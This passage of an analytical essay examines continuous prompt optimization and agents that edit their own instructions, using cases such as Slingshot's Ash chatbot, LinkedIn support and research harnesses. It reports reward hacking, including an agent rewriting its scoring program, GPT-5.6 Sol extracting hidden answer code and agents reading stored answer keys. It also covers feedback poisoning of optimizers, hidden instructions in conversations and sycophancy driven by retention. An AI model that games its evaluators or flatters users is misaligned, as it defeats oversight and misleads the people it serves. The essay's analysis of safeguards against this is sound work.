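The adjusted gain is less than half the measured one. Cycle 1 had an even larger standard error, and its gain fell from 5.91 points to 1.63 after adjustment. Multiplying the adjusted gains gives a total of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation of the selection process gave a similar total, 11.1%.

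Individually uncertain gains can add up to a convincing total because random errors partly cancel while real improvements accumulate. But the total depends heavily on the estimated average of 1.02%, because the formula adds part of that average to every promoted prompt's estimated gain, whatever the prompt's own test showed. With 19 candidates and a typical standard error of three points, the average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the true value could be zero. If it were zero and everything else stayed the same, the total gain would be about 7.6%, with an interval from about −1% to 17%.

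Zhu and colleagues note that their interval treats the fitted values as known, which they say mildly underestimates the uncertainty. This calculation suggests that the underestimate matters. An improvement is still the most likely explanation of the results, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published interval implies.

### The missing long-term comparison

A chained total also assumes that the gains last and combine. The prompt from cycle 1 may have helped its first users because it was new, or a later rewrite may have removed the lines that helped. Keeping one group of users on the original prompt throughout, known as a long-term holdout, would have tested this directly.

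Slingshot kept no such group because its policy forbids leaving users on a prompt that it strongly believes is worse. This is a serious reason when the users may be in distress. But in most of the eight cycles, the results did not justify a strong belief that the old prompt was worse. In cycle 4, the company promoted the new prompt with an estimated 63% chance that it was better.

A 48-hour test of the original prompt against the latest one could have answered part of the question. The standard error in cycle 8 was 3.07 points, so in a test of that size, a true gain of 13% would lie more than four standard errors from zero. Some users would have received the original prompt for two days, but the company had served that prompt before the first cycle, and every A/B test already puts some users on a prompt that turns out to be worse.

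Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the adjusted total. Zhu and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because the app was changing in other ways and the figure has no control group.

### Retention as a target for vulnerable users

People may return to a chatbot because it helps them, flatters them or has become something they depend on. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company which releases only the updates that raise retention is optimizing for retention, even if it never trains a model to keep users. The essay concedes that this pressure is still weak, because the company uses each test only to accept or reject one update. SAGE applies more pressure, because its agents search conversations for behaviours that correlate with the desired outcome and write prompts to encourage those behaviours.

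In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users found the new version absurdly flattering. The update changed the model, not a prompt, but OpenAI chose it in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests looked good and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update despite the testers' concerns. It began withdrawing the update within days.

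*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, users had also been more likely to return daily to the version that won the A/B test. It describes a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it does show that we can't assume frequent use means people benefit.

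#### The reply

Zhu and colleagues call retention an adequate proxy. The app records it automatically, whereas many people don't complete repeated symptom questionnaires. The researchers add that a chatbot can't help people who don't come back, and that among Ash's users, more engagement is associated with greater improvement in depression.

The last claim rests on a study by Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026), *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*. Only 298 users completed the depression questionnaire at the start and again three weeks later.

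A larger study, mostly by Slingshot staff, modestly supports the claim. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Sleep, life satisfaction and relationships improved slightly on average, and inflated self-belief, a possible effect of flattery, did not change. People who used Ash on more days reported somewhat better results, but each measure of use explained only about 1% of the remaining differences between users. The number of messages did not predict these results.

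The study had no control group. It included only people who were still answering questions after four weeks, so anyone who left early because Ash made them feel worse would be missing. Half of the people included had used the app on at least 19 of the 28 days.

Even if use and recovery are strongly linked, a new prompt could bring users back without improving their health. Similarly, people who visit a gym often tend to be fitter, but a gym that opens a café may get more visits without making anyone fitter. To check whether health improves, Slingshot would have to compare symptoms under the old and new prompts over several weeks, which also requires a group that stays on the old prompt. Zhu and colleagues accept that measuring lasting benefit requires a broader evaluation than their short tests.

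The promoted instructions suggest that optimizing for retention did not simply favor flattery. The prompt promoted in cycle 5, "Honest over agreeable", has the largest adjusted gain. Other instructions are harder to judge. Under the final prompt, Ash must never take a conversation deeper than the user has or return to a topic the user has set aside. This respects people's wishes and probably makes them more comfortable. Next-day retention doesn't show whether it helps someone who avoids the subject that troubles them most, which is a clinical question.

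The sycophancy gate is therefore the most valuable part of the design. OpenAI had no such gate in April 2025, and Slingshot's caught a serious regression in cycle 4. But a gate can stop only harms that someone has thought to measure. Users' dependence, for example, would look like good retention and might not appear in any single message.

### Weekly cycles at LinkedIn

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues described a support system that revises its prompts about once a week and after a content update or a detected regression. It uses a genetic algorithm. A language model writes starting prompts from the company's business rules, and the optimizer scores them, keeps the best, blends pairs of them and makes small changes to the results. A full cycle takes between a few hours and several days.

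Business rules are hard constraints, so a prompt that breaks one is discarded or scores zero, however accurate it is. The optimizer therefore can't break a rule to gain accuracy, as it could if the score were a weighted average. Wang and colleagues say the constraints preserve required behaviour, but they don't explain how the system detects a violation. If it checks only the prompt's text, the model may still not follow the rule, as in Han and Kim's study.

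A new prompt must pass offline regression checks and then a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if a safeguard fails. LinkedIn tests new ways of working in new, low-traffic support tasks before extending them to busy ones. It also prepares for faults outside the prompt. When bad data got into a search index, rebuilding the index would have taken hours, so the system sent queries to a set of pages known to be safe and recovered within minutes.

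#### What the live test measured

LinkedIn randomly assigned users to the old or the new system for two weeks.

| Measure | Old system (%) | New system (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without human help | 33.7 | 42.7 | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without human help | 61.9 | 66.6 | 4.8 (3.8 to 5.7) |
| Requests sent to the right human team | 38.2 | 68.8 | 30.6 (23.6 to 37.6) |

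The gains are large. Customer satisfaction did not fall, so the system probably wasn't just making it harder to reach a person. The routing result has the widest interval because it comes from only 356 labelled decisions in each group.

These figures don't show how much the optimized prompts contributed. The old system had a hand-written prompt and a fixed search procedure. The new one had optimized prompts, an agent that decided when to search the help pages, and a new evaluation process. The changes other than the prompts may account for much of the improvement. In an offline test on 100 support chats, the new agent made unsupported claims in fewer than 0.1% of its answers, compared with about 5% to 6% for simpler designs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to rules that make the agent rely on the retrieved articles, not to the genetic search.

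The test also does not show that weekly cycles are better than a single search. It lasted two weeks, enough for about two cycles, and no group received an optimized prompt that then stayed fixed.

The only separate test of the prompt search used 30 requests, which the model had to send either to a help-page search or to a human consultant. The best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3% (20 to 22 correct answers). At that accuracy, the standard error on 30 items is more than eight percentage points. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the search needs both blending and small changes, because accuracy improved less when either was left out, but for the best prompt that conclusion rests on the same two items.

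### How live data change under a changing prompt

Data drift is a change over time in the cases a system handles, such as when customers ask about new products or a chatbot attracts a different group of users. A frozen prompt can then become outdated. Continuous optimization can also lag, because the conversations that inspired a candidate prompt may no longer be typical by the time it reaches users. An A/B test handles part of this well, since both groups use the product in the same week, but it can't show that a gain from January still exists in June. Zhu and colleagues don't know whether their process would eventually stabilize, alternate between similar prompts, or need restarting occasionally.

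Some changes come from the prompt itself. If π*ₜ* is the prompt in cycle *t* and 𝒟(π*ₜ*) is the data that users generate with it, the next prompt is approximately

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{D}(\pi_t)}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\pi),m)\big].$$

Continuous optimization creates a feedback loop because each winning prompt affects the data used to evaluate later prompts. In an offline search, the data stay the same whichever prompt wins.

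Suppose the ticket company uses its daily records as labels. The current prompt labels 80 of every 100 tickets correctly. Staff notice and correct ten of the 20 mistakes, and the other ten stay in the records as correct labels. When the company scores the current prompt against these records, it gets 90, because its ten unnoticed mistakes match the records. A perfect prompt would also get 90, because its labels would differ from the records on those ten tickets. With equal scores, the optimizer would have no basis for ranking the perfect prompt higher. If staff caught fewer than half of the mistakes, the perfect prompt would score lower than the current one.

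To fix this, the company needs engineers to label a random sample of tickets without seeing the model's answer. A few hundred such tickets a month would be a better guide than thousands of uncorrected records.

Losing users can create another feedback loop. If a chatbot's style drives away users who want blunt advice, later conversations will come mostly from people who like the style, and the optimizer will favor prompts that please them. Random assignment makes the comparison between prompts fair only among the users who remain. Replaying old chats, as Dropbox did for its Dash agent, doesn't solve this, because the people in those chats had stayed with the old agent.

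Continuous optimization also tends to refine what a product already does. SAGE finds patterns in existing conversations, so it is unlikely to propose a kind of support that Ash has never given. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to supply such ideas and SAGE to implement and test them.

An automated judge that keeps rewarding the same mistake can reinforce that mistake. At LinkedIn, Wang and colleagues found that their full set of evaluators agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of 100 support chats, while a single overall score agreed on only 67%. A weekly search would have 52 chances a year to exploit such a judge's errors, so a team has to keep checking its judge against human judgments.

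### Manipulated feedback

When live data feed the optimizer, anyone who can send a message or leave a rating can influence the next prompt. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage this could do by giving TextGrad, run with GPT-4.1, hostile data and asking it to make the prompt more helpful. They measured how often the model complied with harmful requests from a standard safety test. The starting rate was 7% or 8%.

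Harmful requests alone did not make the prompt less safe when the metric scored general helpfulness. The optimizer responded to them by making the prompt more cautious. With two other metrics, which separated helpfulness more strictly from safety, the same requests raised the compliance rate by 16 to 18 points. A team's choice of metric can therefore weaken a product's safety even if nobody tampers with the scores.

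Manipulated scores did far more damage, raising the rate by up to 48 points. A second optimizer was about as vulnerable. Text in users' messages that resembled positive feedback raised the rate by 23 points, and an outsider could add it without access to the scoring system. Clearly marking which text came from users reduced that rise to seven points.

These figures are close to a worst case. Zhao and colleagues reported the most harmful prompt found at any point in 50 steps, and most of their experiments used only harmful requests. When they manipulated a tenth of the data, the rate rose by ten points. Their tests also had no release gate. A company that ran every candidate prompt on a fixed set of harmful requests would probably reject the worst ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest scoring outputs with several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements, but they didn't test this.

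Compile-then-review is vulnerable too, since its examples may come from the same live records. But a person can read 300 tickets before a search, while nobody is likely to read the thousands of conversations that continuous optimization can use in every cycle. Privacy rules may also prevent staff from reading them. At Slingshot, return visits are probably harder to fake than ratings. But SAGE's agents read users' conversations and can run commands on a computer, so Slingshot also has to make sure the agents don't follow instructions hidden in a conversation.

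### Choosing between them

Neither Slingshot nor LinkedIn compared continuous optimization with an optimized prompt that stayed fixed, so the choice depends mostly on the task. A team could run this comparison by keeping a random group of users on the fixed prompt for a few months. If that group does as well as the other users, the extra optimization cycles aren't worth their risk.

Compile-then-review suits tasks with reliable labels and stable rules. It is also better when one bad answer could cause serious harm, when the law or a contract requires approval of each version, or when the available live metric poorly reflects what users need.

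It may also be the only practical option for a small product. Suppose 40% of users return the next day and a new prompt brings a relative gain of 3%, about what a good cycle achieved on Ash. That is a difference of 1.2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, a company needs

$$n\approx\frac{2\times0.4\times0.6\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.012^2}\approx26{,}000$$

users in each group. Slingshot worked with less certainty by combining several cycles, but a company with a few hundred users a week can't learn much even that way.

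Continuous optimization makes more sense when the product's content changes every week, traffic is heavy, and the outcome that matters appears within days. The team also needs gates for harms that the optimization target might reward, such as sycophancy, and a tested way to return to the previous prompt. It should keep a small group of users on an older prompt and regularly collect labels that don't depend on the current prompt. Without these safeguards, the team could see scores rise for months without knowing whether users are better off.

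The ticket company probably needs to recompile its prompt only when accuracy falls or the severity policy changes. To check accuracy, its engineers can label 200 random tickets a month without seeing the model's answers, which takes little work. When a recompile is needed, the company can run a new search and have a support engineer read the winning prompt before release. Otherwise, version 7 stays in service.

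## What this shows about changes that agents write themselves

Suppose the ticket company also has a support agent, which drafts replies to customers and can edit its own instruction file. A customer complains about a wrongly refused refund, and the agent adds a rule about refunds to the file. One argument holds that the company can handle this rule like version 7 of its severity prompt:

1. Companies already release prompts whose text no person wrote.
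2. They do so safely when people set the metric, keep test cases away from the optimizer, compare the result with the incumbent, review it and keep the old version.
3. An agent's edits to its own instructions and skills (instruction files for particular kinds of task) can meet the same conditions.
4. The same handling will therefore work for those edits.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly calls the risks of agents that change themselves "manageable with the right engineering controls", such as isolated tests, version control, rollback and human review of skills for high-stakes work. It makes an exception for agents that change their own model weights, a practice it considers out of scope for current production systems.

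### How much experience companies have

Companies do release optimized prompts, but few had done so by late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams with agents in service and found that 9% of 53 agents (about five) used a prompt optimizer. People had written the prompts for the other agents mostly by hand or with a language model's help. Only one of the 20 teams interviewed had explored automated optimization. Use has probably grown since then, and the survey leaves out simpler programs such as Dropbox's relevance judge.

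The evidence that these releases are safe is even weaker. It comes mainly from companies' own accounts, and Dropbox, LinkedIn and Slingshot don't report how often their checks missed a serious fault. Even ten releases without a serious failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per release (the upper 95% confidence limit).

Well-known failures don't show whether optimized prompts are riskier than hand-written ones either. Dingler describes an unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot in May 2025, which put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. That account doesn't suggest that an optimizer wrote the change. But most prompts are hand-written, so most prompt failures would involve hand-written text even if optimized prompts were riskier.

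### Testing an agent's edits

An agent can propose a rule without having the power to make it permanent. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A monitor outside the agent scores its work and reports faults. The agent writes a rule to fix a fault, and a gate replays up to three similar failures and up to two sessions in which the agent had done well. To pass, the rule must raise its target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, on one of the failures, and must not lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

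In 16 runs across several benchmarks and models, the gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that worked before. An agent that tested its rules only on the original failure would have kept all 211.

Some of that damage may be noise. Noise made Han and Kim's selection gate reject even the unchanged initial prompt. Agents with the full system completed more tasks than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear.

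Other systems rely partly on a language model's reading of the edit. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), a model decides whether to accept an edit to a skill by comparing the old and new text, checking whether useful rules remain and whether the new ones are general. This has the same limits as reading an optimized prompt. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) combines two such reviews with a retest against the current version. The reviews block a rule only if both reject it, and an invalid reply never counts as a rejection, so the retest is essential for catching bad rules that the reviews let through.

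Testing each edit separately can also miss gradual damage. *HarnessX* (2026) rejects any edit that breaks a previously solved task, allowing two attempts per task. On one benchmark, five similar edits in a row passed this check, and the sixth was followed by a 14% drop, although no single edit had broken the rule. Allowing two attempts can hide a large decline, because an agent whose chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 60% will still succeed at least once 84% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues reduce the risk of gradual damage by replaying all their collected past cases with all the current rules active.

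An agent's edits can therefore meet many of the conditions for a safe release, but the evidence comes from research systems and benchmarks. That evidence also depends on an arrangement that agents with editable instruction files may lack.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares the two ways of using a prompt optimizer to an agent that edits its own instructions, with or without an outside gate like the one Tayebati and colleagues built.

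| Question | Compile-then-review | Continuous optimization | Agent's edit, no gate | Agent's edit, outside gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the change? | An engineer | A schedule or a drop in quality | The agent, often after one failure | The agent, after the monitor reports a fault |
| Who sets the objective? | The team | The team, though live data affect the scores | The agent | The team |
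| Do tests come before the change takes effect? | Yes | Yes, though some users may take part in the final test | No | The rule can apply provisionally during testing |
| Are author and evaluator separate? | Yes, unless one model both writes and judges | Yes, with the same exception | No | Yes |
| Can the author reach the evaluator? | Not if it only returns text | Possibly, if it has tools | Often, if both use the same files | No, by design |
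| How far does the change spread? | To all users at release | To a test group, then to all users | To every later task that uses the file | To later sessions |

An edit that an agent makes without an outside gate differs from an optimized prompt on all six points. Adding the gate removes the most important differences, because the team then sets the objective and the agent can't change the evaluator. An edit affects every agent that loads the file, so a bad refund rule in a shared skill can reach more customers than the same rule in a file that only one agent uses.

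### A coding agent as the proposer

Some optimizers, including Snowflake's CoCoEvolve, use a coding agent to write the candidates. A person still starts the search and chooses the metric. But unlike an ordinary proposer model, which only returns text, a coding agent can open files and run programs, perhaps including the one that scores its work.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimizer that rewrites an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The agent's task is to write software that works and resists attack. When the researchers removed the protection around the scoring files as a test, the agent edited the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure. In their normal setup, they run each evaluation in an isolated container without network access, keep held-out tasks out of the container, and restore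 the scoring files after every edit.

Isolation alone did not ensure that a high security score meant secure code. In one variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the optimizer accepted any change that didn't reduce the share of working programs. With all the protections in place, the search still reached 100% for both function and security on its 30 tasks. The original harness had produced code that was both working and secure on 46.7% of them. Yu and colleagues inspected the code that the winning harness produced and found that it was not secure.

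The paper attributes the problem to the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the proposer was trying to improve. Its main method therefore relies on held-out tasks. That method produced working, secure code on 86.7% of held-out tasks resembling those in the search and on 66.7% of less similar ones.

Two other optimizers separate the data in a similar way. The coding agent in *Meta-Harness* (2026) sees results from the search tasks but never from the test. *StarHarness* (2026) can add hidden tasks for choosing between candidates, with a fixed acceptance rule and a final test on further tasks. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has an independent agent inspect each candidate program and exclude any that appear to exploit the scoring. That agent could make mistakes, so its check is better used alongside separating the data than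 in place of it.

The company can treat such an optimizer like any other if it enforces the separation through file permissions and hidden tests. Telling the coding agent to leave the scoring program alone would not provide the same protection.

### A judge that is optimized and then used for optimization

Dropbox optimized the judges for its Dash chat agent before using them to optimize the agent's prompt. The output of the first search became the metric for the second. If *j* is a version of the judge and π a version of the agent's prompt, the two searches are

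$$J=\arg\max_j\ \text{agreement}(j,\text{human labels}),\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \text{score}_J(\pi).$$

Human labels set the judge's objective, and the judge has to stay fixed while the optimizer works on the agent. If the company instead kept adjusting the judge to the agent's latest answers without new human labels, the agent and the judge could converge on the same mistakes, which would raise the scores.

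*Agent-GWO* (2026) prevents this by freezing the judge's prompt before any experiments. Where correct answers exist, it uses the judge only to break ties. But for tasks without checkable answers, the judge's scores determine which agents do best, so any fixed bias in the judge still affects the result.

A frozen judge can also become outdated. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which a judge agrees less and less with people because the cases or the company's policies have changed. The PromptOps controller decides when to optimize the judge again, using accumulated human feedback.

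The company can combine the two approaches by freezing the judge during each search and recalibrating it between searches. After each recalibration, it has to score the incumbent's answers again, because a candidate that scores 78 with a stricter new judge may be better than an incumbent that scored 80 with the old one.

Wahi also divides authority within the loop. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third reviews the edit's wording. Only a separate coordinating agent can run tests or apply the edit. However, the drafting model retains the reviewer's objections across up to three retries, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer without fixing the underlying problem.

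### An agent that optimizes its own prompt

Suppose the support agent notices repeated refund errors and starts GEPA on its own system prompt. If engineers chose the metric, the examples and the release gate, the agent only starts the search and perhaps writes the candidates, so the company can test and review the result as it would any optimized prompt. If the agent can also choose the examples or change the metric, it can influence what counts as an improvement.

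*Exo* (2026) lets an agent edit the code that runs it. A protected program outside the agent, called a guardian, builds the new version and decides whether to activate it. The default guardian checks only that the code builds, so it would pass a version that deleted the refund rule. The company would need the richer tests that *Exo* also allows.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) applies a stricter gate to a riskier kind of change, in which a language model writes programs that edit its own weights. An edit takes effect only if the edited model beats the current one on hidden problems. The model can't read those problems or their answers, but it is told each earlier candidate's accuracy and the ID numbers of the problems that candidate newly solved or stopped solving. Because these results can guide the next attempt, the gate becomes less reliable with repeated use, like any reused test set.

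An agent can also keep proposing edits indefinitely, so ordinary significance tests would eventually let harmful ones through, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' simulation. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a gate designed to limit that risk however many edits the agent proposes. The agent proposes changes to only three parts of its harness: a threshold that forces an edit, its step budget and its strategy guidance.

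A simple way to limit the total risk is to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first edit, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each edit after that. The sum never exceeds 5%, but later edits need much stronger evidence to pass.

### When the loop writes its own specification

Dingler objects to letting an agent decide what it should be optimized for, because "a loop that authors its own specification optimizes toward its own blind spots". In Dingler's eight-ticket run, one command-line agent both followed the instruction and rewrote it, but it did not write the examples or the metric. If an agent writes those too, a misunderstanding of the task will affect both its work and the test of that work.

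For example, the support agent may not know that customers can get a refund after a billing outage. It would then leave such cases out of its tests, refuse the refunds and get a perfect score. More rounds of optimization wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Having a person write the tests would help even if that person knew the task no better than the agent. Suppose the person and the agent each overlook 10% of the company's requirements. If their omissions are unrelated, they will both overlook only 1% of the requirements. If the agent writes the tests, the tests may leave out the same 10% as its replies. In practice, the person's and the agent's omissions will overlap by more than 1%, because both may have read the same incomplete policy.

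The best reply to Dingler is that people also miss requirements, and an agent may find some of them. After reading a thousand complaints, the support agent might notice that customers need a delivery date, which no engineer had put in the metric. Complaints and crashes also come from outside the loop, so they can expose errors in a specification the agent wrote. On this view, an agent may draft its own tests if people or events beyond its control can prove them wrong.

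This reply works for faults that someone notices. But if a customer accepts a wrong refusal and never writes again, neither the agent's tests nor the complaint records will show a problem. A person who knows the refund policy still has to approve the metric and check a random sample of cases. Dingler's run doesn't settle the disagreement, because a person had written its severity rubric.

### AskALCF and CineForge

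Two systems from 2026 use many of these controls. Argonne National Laboratory runs an assistant that answers questions from users of its supercomputers. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses why the assistant's answers fail, for instance because the page needed is missing from the documentation or the search didn't find it. The system can draft repairs, but experts must approve every change before it reaches production.

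The researchers first tested changes to the diagnostic rules and judge instructions. Experts determined the correct diagnosis for 150 answers, and these reference diagnoses stayed fixed. Before testing a change, the team recorded which cases should improve and which should stay the same. It accepted three of the 12 proposed changes. The number of diagnoses that matched the experts' rose from 108 to 123. On the 52 answers kept out of the design work, it rose from 35 to 40. Even if that gain came from five corrected diagnoses and no new errors, an exact paired test would give *p* = 0.06.

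The team also tested an edit that didn't change an instruction's meaning. It altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two diagnoses changed in both. A team without this control could have mistaken random changes for progress.

An experiment that changed the assistant's own prompt to stop it asking unnecessary questions shows why repeat runs matter. With Claude Opus 4.8 on 288 test questions, the number of replies that asked for clarification fell from 145 to 101. But running the old prompt again gave 128, so the new prompt accounts for about 27 of the 44-reply drop. With the new prompt, the assistant also failed more often to ask when it should have, which a count of clarifying questions alone would not show. These failures rose from 4 to 9 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6.

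AskALCF is better evidence for how to test a change than for whether agents' own edits are safe. People proposed the three changes that improved the diagnoses, and none of the documentation changes the system drafted has reached production.

*CineForge* (2026) comes closer to self-editing. The system turns stories into long videos and changes its own production policy, which includes prompt rules, thresholds and review procedures. It proposes an edit only after the same fault has occurred in several stories. Each edit must specify the part it changes, use a permitted type of change, and record the version to restore if it fails. The system finalizes its list of candidate edits before it receives new stories for testing, then compares them with the current policy on those stories. It adopts at most one edit per round, without an expert's approval.

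Over three rounds, the average video score on 45 held-out scripts rose from 4.024 to 4.380 out of 5, with gains shrinking from 0.171 in the first round to 0.049 in the third. The metric behind these scores was not used to choose the edits, which avoids the problem of using one judge for both search and approval. Its rankings correlated fairly well with experts' (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

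The edits can change the system's own review thresholds, though, so a fall in reported faults could mean better videos or a more lenient review. To separate the two, the researchers used one frozen reviewer for all versions. It found 30.8% fewer faults on new scripts after the first round.

*CineForge* also gives a statistical guarantee for a series of edits. Let *n* be the number of new stories, *K* the number of candidates, *m* the required gain and δ the accepted chance of error in that round. If each measured gain lies between −*C* and *C*, the average must be at least

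$$m+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The chances of error for all rounds must add up to no more than a fixed total. Each round of the experiments had 15 new stories, which is enough to certify only a very large improvement. With one candidate, a 5% chance of error and a required gain of zero, an edit would need an average gain of 63% of the maximum to pass. The guarantee applies to the structure of the production plan, not to the quality of the finished video.

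### Which controls carry over

Frozen versions work the same way for an agent's edits as for optimized prompts. The support agent can write a new rule in a draft while customers still get replies based on the approved file. Edits can also be restricted in the same way, provided that code enforces the limits. For example, the agent might be allowed to improve its explanations but not change the refund limit. Rollback restores the old file, but it can't undo refunds that the agent has already paid or remove copies of the rule from other agents' files.

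Held-out tests remain useful if the agent can't read them and doesn't receive detailed results after every attempt. Human review of edits before they are admitted also remains useful, but there may be too many edits for people to review. Slingshot's clinicians reviewed a few prompts per cycle, while Tayebati and colleagues' gate rejected an average of 24 rules per run after replay, in addition to those it accepted. A company with many agents would probably have to reserve human review for rules about money, safety or access to accounts.

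Automatic acceptance, regression gates and limits on statistical error depend on a fixed objective and an evaluator that the agent can't influence. They all use scores, and an agent that can exploit the test can raise its score without doing the task any better.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods when METR tried to measure its time horizon. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

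| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The test does show that a capable agent may exploit an evaluator even when nobody has asked it to improve its score over repeated rounds. The result isn't a failure rate for self-editing agents, because the model was not editing its own instructions.

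A release gate can make the same error. Suppose the support agent solves 60 of 100 test cases honestly. After an edit to its instructions, it solves 55 honestly and finds the stored answers to ten more. Its score rises from 60 to 65, so the gate accepts a worse version, which will also look for stored answers in later tests. Wahi reports a real example in which agents that had read stored answer keys scored 100%, when their true success rate was 68%.

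Wahi's response includes canary cases, which no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. A company can also examine traces, as METR did with access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning. METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. If a later model appears to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

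Tayebati and colleagues assume that their agent does not try to get around the gate. A company that adopts their design has to test that assumption again whenever it changes the model.
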